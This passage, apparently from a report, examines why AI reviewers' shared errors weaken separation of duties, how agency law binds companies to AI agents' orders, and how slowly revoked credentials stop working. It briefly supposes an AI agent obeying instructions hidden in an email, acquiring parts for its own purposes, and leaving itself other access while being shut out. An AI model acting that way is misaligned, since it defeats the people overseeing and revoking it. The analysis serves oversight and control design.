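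These approvers were paying attention, but they shared the same wrong belief about the software, so a fourth person with the same training might well have approved the payment too. The total leaving the bank was more than a hundred times the interest due, so someone who knew nothing about the three fields could have caught the error by comparing the two amounts.

### Several signatures at Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, which is normally offline. Moving money out required at least three signers (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to a more accessible wallet. Intruders had altered what the signers saw, and the real transaction gave the thieves control of the cold wallet and all 401,347 units of the currency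 ether in it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the theft at about $1.5 billion.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign the transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports his statement that it was disguised for every signer. The signatures were genuine, and the thieves didn't need to steal anyone's key. All the signers relied on one outside supplier's transaction platform, so deceiving all of them took little more work than deceiving one.

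The signers' everyday mistakes may have been nearly independent, because one might be tired while another was in a hurry. A test of those mistakes could then have given a low ρ, but it would not have applied on the day of the theft, when all the signers saw the same false information.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. Bybit's transaction platform was one such mechanism, and so is an AI model that assists every approver.

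### One model behind every approver

Suppose the pump maker receives a letter, apparently from a foundry, with new bank details. The AI purchasing agent drafts the change and summarizes the letter as "supplier has confirmed a new account". The purchasing manager asks the assistant in her email program whether the request is in order, and the finance clerk asks the assistant in the accounting software. Both assistants run on the same model as the agent. If that model fails to detect the slight misspelling in the sender's address, both people may be told that the request is in order.

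Each use of the model makes the error harder to find. An approver can catch a mistake in the draft by comparing it with the summary, but only if the summary is right. If it isn't, she has to open the letter, and she is less likely to do that after an assistant has reported no problems.

A small model shows the effect on a company's checks. Suppose the shared summary hides the problem in a share s of bad requests, and everyone who relies on it then misses the problem. For the rest, each approver misses independently with probability m. The chance that all n approvers miss is

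s + (1 − s)mⁿ

With invented values of 5% for s and 10% for m, each approver misses 14.5% of bad requests. The table compares them with independent approvers who miss just as many:

| Number of approvers | All miss, independent | All miss, shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 5.0% |

The company can't get below 5% no matter how many approvers it adds, yet the correlation between any two of them is about 0.31, which may not look alarming.

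It is uncertain how readily people adopt a model's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for forecasters' movement towards the correct answer, it found no significant shift towards what AI models would have predicted. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were much more accurate than the models. A busy clerk who sees an AI summary beside the "approve" button has more reason to rely on AI than they did.

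### How often different models make the same mistake

The pump maker could use one company's model to draft the change and another's to check it. This would help most if the two models tended to fail on different requests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both failed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated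 link between the two models.

These percentages can't take the place of ρ in the formula. An approver can be wrong about a bad request only by approving it, so what matters is how often two models are wrong at the same time. Error consistency compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match in this way on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. For two equally accurate reviewers who can only approve or refuse, this number is the same as ρ.

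*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When nine models judged the answers of others, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable model from Meta 67% correct. At the pump maker, a reviewing model might be too lenient towards a draft from an agent that tends to make the same errors.

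Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 more recent models from nine companies and found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones. On the easier mix, the correlation was only slightly lower for models from different companies (0.46) than for models from the same company (0.53). If those figures held for approval requests and each model missed 11% of the bad ones, 6.4% of bad requests would get past both models if they came from the same company and 5.7% if they came from different companies.

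Chen then tested 67 models from 21 companies on mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). His best estimate of that rate from correlations between pairs of models was 2.1%, so a company that compares its reviewers only two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together, as in the shared-summary example. Seventeen problems aren't many, and a few could reflect errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

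The correlation also varies with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.24 for models acting as judges, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.59 for small models making rough numerical estimates. Spiro found 0.77 for yes-or-no forecasts by three older models and contrasted that with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. His figure probably overstates the problem because it measures errors against the actual outcomes. By that measure, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently.

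None of these studies tested models on payments or bank details, so the pump maker can't look up its own value of ρ. It also shouldn't avoid better models just because their mistakes are more alike. Suppose an upgrade cuts each reviewer's misses from 11% to 5% but raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of bad requests that both reviewers miss would fall from 5.1% to 3.1%, so the company would still gain, though less than it would with independent reviewers.

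### Using a different model

Asking the same model for a second opinion adds very little. In the study of numerical estimates, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91. Changing the instructions may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies of a model different strategies for solving mathematics problems did not fix their shared errors. Retraining did not fix the problem in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where a judge trained again from a different random starting point was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

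Using a model from another company is better on average, but the company's name is a poor guide to how similar two models' errors will be. In a test of AI fact-checkers, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Google model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A likely reason, given in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that companies train their models on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same earlier models. That paper also cites a study of AI-written software in which combining models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

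The pump maker would do better to test candidate models on its own requests. It could plant 500 false requests in a test copy of its software and count how many both models approve. If each misses 11%, the company should expect about 6 shared misses if the models are independent and about 30 if ρ is 0.5. With only 50 requests, the expected counts are about 1 and 3, which are too close to distinguish reliably. The most accurate second model may not be the best choice. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a program trained to combine 15 models' forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to the more accurate ones.

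How the company combines the opinions also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Separation of duties can make use of a lone correct answer because one refusal stops a request, but this also means that one mistaken refusal can stop a good request. If 15 models each wrongly refused 2% of good requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop about 26% of them.

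With just two models, the delays may be acceptable. The company would also have to pay for both, give another supplier access to its invoices and test the pair again whenever either supplier updated its model.

### Using different evidence

A different model still can't find a problem that isn't in the material it receives. If the purchasing agent sends both reviewers the same misleading summary, they may have no way to tell it is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about software, where any number of models still check the code against a specification none of them wrote.

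The finance clerk could instead phone the foundry on a number from an old contract and ask whether it has changed banks. At Citibank, comparing the payment with the interest due would have served the same purpose. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* recommends that signers in cases like Bybit's check the underlying transaction data as well as the display. Few people can read such data unaided, so most signers would need a second program to translate it, preferably one from a different supplier running on a separate device.

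Evidence may be less independent than it looks. If the purchasing agent can edit the supplier directory, a clerk who takes a supplier's phone number from it may end up calling whoever sent the false letter. The company should keep the number somewhere the agent can't edit it.

The main drawback of the calls is the time they take. If suppliers change their bank details 60 times a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the clerk spends 15 hours a year on them. Calling about each of 10,000 invoices would take 2,500 hours, more than one full-time job. The company could reserve calls for new accounts and unusually large payments, but then somebody has to decide which payments count as unusual, and that shouldn't be the agent that requests them.

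### One reviewer without AI

The company could also have one approver work without AI advice. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' mistakes were nearly independent of the classifier's, with a correlation of about 0.09 when adjusted for their different miss rates, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

A second AI reviewer as good as the classifier, whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the classifier's, would be expected to catch 44.5% of those misses, or about 52 commands. A good AI reviewer can therefore catch more ordinary mistakes than an inattentive person, even though its errors are far from independent of the first AI's. An unassisted person would have to catch more than 44.5% of the first AI's misses to do better. She might manage that if she had a few requests a day, the original documents and time to read them, but probably not if she had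 hundreds of requests an hour.

The unassisted reviewer is more valuable when someone sets out to deceive the models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a trick that works on one model may also work on others. Two AI reviewers' errors could then be much more correlated than in any test of ordinary mistakes, as may have happened with the signers at Bybit. People can be deceived too, as the Arup case shows, but a letter that fools two models won't necessarily fool her, so a fraudster may need another way to deceive her.

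Keeping AI out of her decision takes some effort. Her email program may summarize the foundry's letter before she opens it, and the colleague she asks for advice may be reading an AI's answer aloud. The company could let her use AI after she has recorded her own decision, which would preserve her independent judgement and still let her correct it. It would also have to accept slower approvals and keep at least one person who knows suppliers and invoices well enough to judge a request alone. Keeping such a person will become harder if the agent does most of the purchasing, since employees will have fewer chances to learn the work.

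## When an AI agent's commitments bind the person it acts for

If none of the pump maker's reviewers stops a bad order, it reaches a supplier, who may start work on it at once. Suppose the company told its AI purchasing agent never to spend more than $10,000 on an order, and the agent orders $50,000 of parts from a foundry that doesn't know about the limit. The law of agency has long dealt with the same problem when human employees exceed their instructions. In that field, an agent is a person who acts for another, here called a legal agent to avoid confusion with software.

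### Actual and apparent authority

The usual starting point in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow, although no legislature enacted it. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. A human buyer with a $10,000 limit therefore has no actual authority to spend $50,000.

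She may still have apparent authority, which is the power to bind a principal because an outsider reasonably believes she has the right to do so. That belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct. Actual authority depends instead on the legal agent's reasonable belief (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). The pump maker gives outsiders grounds for believing in her authority when it appoints her as its buyer and pays for what she orders.

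A stranger who calls the foundry and says he buys for the pump maker can't bind the pump maker by that claim alone, however convincing he sounds. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". But the pump maker may become liable if it learns that the foundry believes the stranger and may act on that belief, and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct the mistake.

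A company can also accept an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the purchasing manager hears about the $50,000 order and tells the foundry to go ahead, the order binds the company as if it had given permission from the start. Using the parts can have the same effect. She can't ratify only part of the order, and she generally has to know the important facts when she ratifies it. That second requirement could cause difficulty when the AI agent that placed an order also pays the invoice, because the payment looks like acceptance even though no person at the company knew about the order or the payment.

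### Why software is not a legal agent

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which both agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Kleinberger (2011), in an agency textbook, concludes that a computer program cannot be a legal agent even when it serves as an intermediary. The law doesn't regard a program as a person, so a program can't enter such a relationship or owe anyone loyalty.

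The pump maker can't escape its order on that ground, because other laws cover contracts that software makes. The main American one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*) allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent is software that acts without a person's review, and the name doesn't make it a legal agent.

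The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the word "decision" for what a system does because it might imply that the system has a will.

Under the Model Law, the parties can agree in advance on a procedure for attributing an automated action to a person. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court could identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is attributed to that person even if the result was unexpected.

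This only settles whose act it was. Each country's other laws determine the consequences, including whether a mistake excuses the buyer. The Model Law also has an optional article on unexpected actions, under which the foundry could not rely on an order if two conditions held:

1. The pump maker could not reasonably have expected its system to place the order.
2. The foundry knew, or should have known, that the pump maker didn't expect it.

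The article also covers interference by third parties. It might therefore help a company whose agent followed instructions hidden in an email, but only if the supplier should have realized something was wrong.

### The $50,000 order

If a human buyer had placed the order, the pump maker would probably have to pay. It had put her in charge of purchasing, and $50,000 is less than the company spends on parts in a working day, so the foundry had no reason to be suspicious. Under the Restatement, a principal can't use private instructions to reduce a buyer's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected, even when the outsider doesn't know that the buyer is acting for someone else.

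With software the likely result is the same, though the reasoning differs. The order counts as the company's own, and the $10,000 limit is an intention the company kept to itself. Courts generally interpret an order by what the other side could reasonably understand from it. Changing the facts can change the answer:

| Facts | Does the pump maker have to pay? |
|---|---|
| The foundry was never told of the limit | Probably |
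| The foundry has agreed that orders above $10,000 need the manager's signature | Almost certainly not |
| The limit appears only on a web page the foundry had no reason to read | Probably |
| The order is for seals worth $200, and a salesperson notices the price | Probably not |
| The company has paid for six similar orders without objecting | Almost certainly |

If the agent avoided an agreed limit by splitting the purchase into five $10,000 orders, a foundry that received them all within an hour might have reason to ask about them, but one that received them over a month probably wouldn't.

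The six earlier orders matter because the foundry learns what is normal from the company's conduct. A human buyer might also reasonably conclude that her employer no longer cared about the limit, which would give her actual authority. An AI agent's legal power can therefore grow in much the same way as its permissions. If the accounting software pays every invoice that matches an order, the company may create such a pattern of conduct without anyone deciding to.

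The rule about an agent's own claims is harder to apply to software. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the foundry that it is authorized to spend up to $100,000. If a human buyer said this, the foundry would need some support for it from the pump maker. But if the software is the pump maker's tool, its message is arguably the pump maker's own statement, and the foundry may be entitled to believe it. None of the law discussed here settles this, but a Canadian case about a chatbot suggests how a court might approach it.

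### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. According to the law firm Lerners, the answer linked to a page that contradicted it, but Moffatt didn't open the link. Air Canada then refused to refund the difference in fare.

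In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt. The tribunal thought Air Canada was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (quoted in Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*), and rejected the idea. It found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The damages were $650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares (Mondaq, *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*).

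The tribunal awarded this sum for negligent misrepresentation, without holding that the chatbot had apparent authority or had made a contract. A customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation has to show that the company was careless, which a contract claim normally doesn't require, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. Still, Moffatt got roughly the refund the chatbot had described, and the airline couldn't escape liability by blaming the software.

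### When neither side notices an absurd price

When two programs make a contract, no salesperson is there to notice an absurd price. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such trades in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the normal rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

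Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake, which can release one side from a contract if it made a basic mistake and the other side knew. Four of the five judges rejected the argument and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Since a program has no knowledge of its own, they looked at what its programmer knew. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the trade, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. Quoine would have needed to show that B2C2's programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had tried to take advantage of that.

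The majority found that B2C2's programmer did not have this in mind, and thought that any mistake was about how the exchange worked, not the terms of the contracts. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, summarizes his test, under which a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that something fundamental had gone wrong.

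Suppose the foundry's sales program offers the $200 seals for $50,000, also 250 times the normal price, and the purchasing agent accepts. The pump maker would probably have to pay under the majority's approach, unless the foundry's programmer had set out to exploit such mistakes, but probably not under Mance's. UNCITRAL's optional article may be closer to Mance's approach because it also covers what the foundry should have known.

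The programs in the Singapore case always produced the same output from the same input, so a programmer could in principle have predicted their offers. Nobody can do that reliably for a language model, and the people who deployed one may have had no belief about the price it would quote. That would make the majority's test difficult to apply. Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents, although it makes contracts less certain for honest traders who happen to get a very good price.

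### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company can authorize software to act for it, but that doesn't oblige anyone else to give the software access. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon's website through customers' own accounts. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the precedent in Amazon's favour, a 2016 ruling that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly given that company their passwords.

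In March 2026, a district judge barred Comet from Amazon's site. She found that Comet lacked Amazon's authorization, whatever permission the user had given, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

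The ruling depended on how Comet worked. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that Comet sent screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on where to go next, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. A court might rule differently on an assistant that ran entirely on its maker's servers. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the hacking laws and the evidence before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

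A software trade association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its AI agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The appeals court nevertheless left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. It amended its complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, whose users saw a message saying that unauthorized AI agents violated Amazon's conditions of use (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In December, a judge dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

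So far, a user's permission has helped Perplexity against a hacking claim, but it hasn't given anyone a right to use an AI agent on Amazon. That permission may also have moved some of the risk to users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue them instead. The same question could arise for the pump maker, whose agent logs in at the small foundry as the purchasing manager. If the foundry's terms prohibit AI agents, the pump maker may have breached them and still have to pay for what the agent ordered.

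### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

The pump maker can withdraw the agent's mandate at any time, but suppliers may be entitled to rely on it until they have reason to know it has been withdrawn. Under the Restatement, a principal ends a human legal agent's actual authority by notifying her, but her apparent authority continues until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that she acts for the principal. Lawyers sometimes call this lingering authority.

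Suppose the pump maker takes purchasing away from the AI agent on a Friday and tells 150 of its 200 suppliers. On Monday, an order the agent had already queued reaches one of the other 50. That supplier has filled the agent's orders for a year and hasn't been told of the change, so the pump maker will probably have to pay. Closing the agent's account isn't enough to end its legal authority. The pump maker also has to notify everyone who has been relying on that authority.

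A notice on the company's website may not be enough for a supplier who never visits it. A letter is safer, but if only an AI system reads it, it is unclear whether the supplier "knows" that the mandate has ended. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish what the user of an automated system knows or intends, but left the question to judges.

### Whether to extend agency law to AI

In their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued that the law should treat autonomous programs as legal agents of their users. Agency law already has rules for agents who use their own judgement and sometimes exceed their instructions. Suppose a company's software places a bizarre order with a foundry that no one at the company foresaw. If the software is merely a tool, that order is as much the company's act as one its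 manager typed. Under agency law, to hold the company to the unforeseen order, the foundry would have to show that it reasonably believed the software had authority to place it.

One objection is that software can't owe duties. A human buyer has a duty to stay within her actual authority, and if she exceeds it, she may lose her job or have to compensate her employer. If her order doesn't bind the company, the foundry can often sue her. Software has no job or savings to lose. But the Restatement separates the power to bind a principal from the capacity to owe duties, so a person with little legal capacity, such as a child, can sometimes make a contract for an adult. This rule covers only persons, but it shows that an agent can bind a principal even when the agent isn't worth suing.

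Another objection is that companies would keep the orders that turned out well and disown the rest by claiming their software had exceeded its authority. Apparent authority would prevent much of this by holding them to any order that looked normal. The two approaches therefore differ mainly over very strange orders, and UNCITRAL's optional article narrows that difference by letting the user disown some of them.

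It may matter more which company is responsible for the software. If the pump maker rents its agent from an AI company that designs, runs and updates it, both companies have some control over what the agent orders. The Model Law doesn't affect any claim the pump maker has against its provider, so their contract may decide who ultimately bears the loss. Buyers and sellers can also agree on rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms being drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

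### Why outsiders act without checking

These rules make an AI agent's position more powerful by making it safer for outsiders to do what it asks. Suppose the foundry receives 5,000 orders a year and would need ten minutes to confirm each by phone. The calls would take 833 hours, or about five months of one employee's time. Since customers have to pay for orders that look normal, the foundry can skip almost all of the calls.

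An AI system trying to get parts for its own purposes might not need the contract to be enforceable. It would only need the foundry to make and ship the parts before anyone objected. A court could later decide whether the pump maker or the foundry bore the cost, but the parts might be somewhere else by then.

The law protects suppliers only while their belief that the agent has authority is reasonable. If the purchasing agent tried to rent a data centre, the owner might wonder why a pump maker needed one and call the company to check. The pump maker can also give its suppliers a reason to check by notifying each of them in writing that any order above $10,000 needs the manager's signature. A foundry that then shipped $50,000 of parts without the signature would risk not being paid.

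## How quickly withdrawn authority stops working

A letter to suppliers can end the purchasing agent's authority in law, but the agent's passwords, keys and tokens go on working until a computer refuses them. To shut the agent out completely, the pump maker has to get through five stages:

1. Somebody notices that the agent is misusing its access.
2. Somebody with the right to withdraw the access decides to do so.
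3. An administrator issues the revocation, for example by deleting a key or closing an account.
4. The change spreads to every system that accepts the credential.
5. Staff find and remove whatever the agent created in the meantime, such as new keys or accounts.

In the formula for the value that authority yields, T covers the first four stages, and also the fifth if the agent has left itself another means of access.

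Several organizations have timed parts of this process. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services. METR (2026) described the theft of its key to a paid AI model. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) and Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) cover passwords, keys and tokens that programmers left in public code.

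| Credential | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted Google API key | Worked for a median of about 16 minutes, at most about 23 | Leon ran ten trials, sending 3 to 5 requests a second after each deletion |
| Deleted Gemini key in Google's newer format | Worked for about 1 minute | A further test by Leon |
| Deleted Google service-account key | Worked for about 5 seconds | A further test by Leon |
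| Deleted Amazon Web Services (AWS) key | Worked for about 4 seconds | An earlier test by Eduard Agavriloae, cited by Leon |
| METR's stolen key | The thief used it for about three weeks | METR's investigation |
| Leaked secrets that worked in 2022 | 64% still worked in January 2026 | GitGuardian retested them |
| Working credentials in public code | Half had been public for more than 784 days | Truffle Security scanned 224 million code repositories and tested what it found in July 2026 |

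Aikido published Leon's tests. Like GitGuardian and Truffle Security, it sells security products, so all three gain when companies worry about slow revocation. Leon's method is simple enough for anyone with a Google account to repeat. The two large scans are harder to check, but in both, many exposed credentials kept working for years.

### Noticing misuse

The thief who took METR's key in March 2026 used model credits worth about $600,000. METR's tests of AI models often use a lot of computing and produce odd error messages, so a surge in both didn't stand out. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no budget to exhaust, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on such a key.

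The thief used an average of about $1,200 in credits an hour over three weeks. At that rate, METR would have saved about $400,000 in credits if it had noticed after one week instead of three. If the key had kept working for 16 minutes after METR cancelled it, as Google's keys did, the thief would have used only about $320 more.

A bill might have alerted METR sooner, but bills can also come too late. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who say someone ran up the $82,000 on their key in two days. At a steady rate, the charges would have passed $1,000 in about 35 minutes. An alert at that level could have prevented most of the charges, provided the usage figures were up to date and someone was available to act on them.

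### Deciding to act

A leaked key can keep working for weeks after someone reports it. According to Krebs on Security (2025), GitGuardian warned an employee of the AI company xAI on 2 March 2025 that a key to the company's internal language models was public. The key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then told xAI's security team, and within hours someone had removed the code that contained the key. Removing code doesn't cancel a key, so anyone who has already copied the key can keep using it.

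GitGuardian's figures suggest that owners who don't revoke a secret early seldom revoke it at all. Of the secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them in 2025, 77% still worked in January 2026. The share was 70% for those found in 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. If owners behaved alike in each of those years, a secret that still worked the January after it was found had about an 83% chance (0.64 ÷ 0.77) of still working three years later.

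Truffle Security's median of 784 days covers only credentials that still worked when the company tested them, so it doesn't measure how long owners typically take to revoke a key. A key that its owner cancelled after an hour, for example, isn't in the figure. The collection of code the company searched closed in August 2025, so every credential it tested had been public for at least eleven months.

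Sometimes nobody is responsible for deciding whether to revoke access. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes a warning in Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report that AI agents accumulate access "that's rarely revoked". Microsoft wants every agent to have a named person who is accountable for it. At the pump maker, that person would have to know why the agent got each permission and have the authority to remove it without waiting for a committee.

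### When operations depend on the credential

GitGuardian says companies keep the old secrets because replacing them could cause a failure in live systems. In announcing the report, GitGuardian (2026) put more weight on poor governance, which its products are meant to improve. The two explanations are compatible, since a company with no record of which programs use a key can't predict what will break when it deletes the key.

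Suppose one key connects the purchasing agent, the accounting software and the warehouse system. If the pump maker deletes it, deliveries stop for a day at a cost of $100,000. If the agent really is misusing the key, waiting another day will cost $400,000. With p as the probability of misuse, D as the cost of disruption and L as the loss from waiting, revocation is worthwhile on average when

p > D ÷ L

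The company should therefore act only if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 25%. If it has rehearsed placing orders by hand, and the disruption would cost $20,000, it can act at 5%. An agent that takes over more of the company's daily work raises D, so its managers need stronger evidence to justify stopping it.

In mid-May 2026, someone used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish malicious software. Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, and the same attacker seems to have used them weeks later to compromise 73 of Microsoft's code repositories. Clubic's *73 dépôts GitHub de Microsoft piratés* reports that an automatic system on GitHub then disabled all 73 in 105 seconds. One of them held a tool that other companies use to release their own software, and every release process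 that relied on it stopped.

METR took more drastic action when it learned in May 2026 that hackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A research group can work that way for a few days, but a hospital or a bank would find it much harder.

### Spreading the change

After an administrator closes an account, other systems may keep accepting it, depending on how they check tokens. A system can check with the issuing server at every request that the token is still valid. A withdrawal then takes effect at the next request, but every request has to wait for the server's response, and users are locked out if that server fails.

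Many services avoid this by checking the token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting anyone. They then have no way to learn that the company has closed the agent's account:

```
10:00  agent receives a token that lasts one hour
10:10  company closes the agent's account
10:11  service checks the signature and expiry time → accepts the request
11:00  token expires
11:01  agent asks for a new token → refused
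```

If the company withdraws the agent's authority at a random moment in the token's hour, the agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average. A five-minute token would cut that to two and a half minutes. But a company with 30,000 agents would then have to issue 6,000 tokens a minute instead of 500. Biometric Update cites NIST's advice that credentials should be valid only for as long as agents need them, which could be a few minutes for a short task.

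Cached permissions add a further delay. To save time, a service may look up whether the agent can approve invoices and reuse the answer for ten minutes. Removing the agent's role changes the central record but not the cached answer. If the service also ignores the token's expiry time while it uses the cached answer, the agent in the example could still approve invoices until almost 11:10. A service that checks permission only at the start of a job may let a long job finish hours after the role is removed.

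Continuous re-checking is a compromise between the two methods. In Microsoft's version, the identity service notifies mail and document services when someone disables an account or changes a password, and those services then refuse the old token. According to Microsoft's documentation, the notice can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Because the services no longer rely on expiry to end access, tokens can last up to 28 hours. If a notice never arrived, an agent could keep its access until its token expired.

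Closing the purchasing agent's account may not stop its three sub-agents if each has its own token. The Huawei proposal to re-check the whole chain of delegation at every request would stop them, as long as the service doing the check had the latest information.

Google checks keys on many servers, which register a deletion at different times. A minute after deletion, 79% of Leon's requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A thief can keep sending requests until one reaches a server that hasn't registered the deletion. Leon had no way to speed up the deletion or find out when it was complete, and he advises allowing 30 minutes for it to take effect. His tests may understate the worst case because he limited how fast he sent requests.

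Google's service-account keys, which software uses to log in to its own account, stopped working in about five seconds, so the company's size doesn't make such long delays unavoidable. Google at first declined to change anything, saying the delay was a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026 it reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug. Leon's post doesn't mention a fix, so it is unclear whether deleted keys still work for as long as they did before.

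### Certificates that browsers go on accepting

A certificate authority can revoke a website's certificate by adding it to a published list or by answering "revoked" when a browser checks its status. The lists became too long for browsers to download every day. Checking each certificate individually slows browsing and reveals to the authority which sites a person visits. Most browsers also accepted a certificate if no answer came, because rejecting it would have let a fault at one authority block every site that used that authority. An attacker who controls someone's connection, as the one who exploited DigiNotar's certificates did, can block the answer so that such a browser accepts a revoked certificate.

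Browser makers now distribute revocation data themselves. Chrome's list covers only selected certificates. Since 2025, desktop Firefox has used a compressed list that covers nearly all certificates. Even a complete browser list doesn't protect other programs that make secure connections, many of which never check for revocation.

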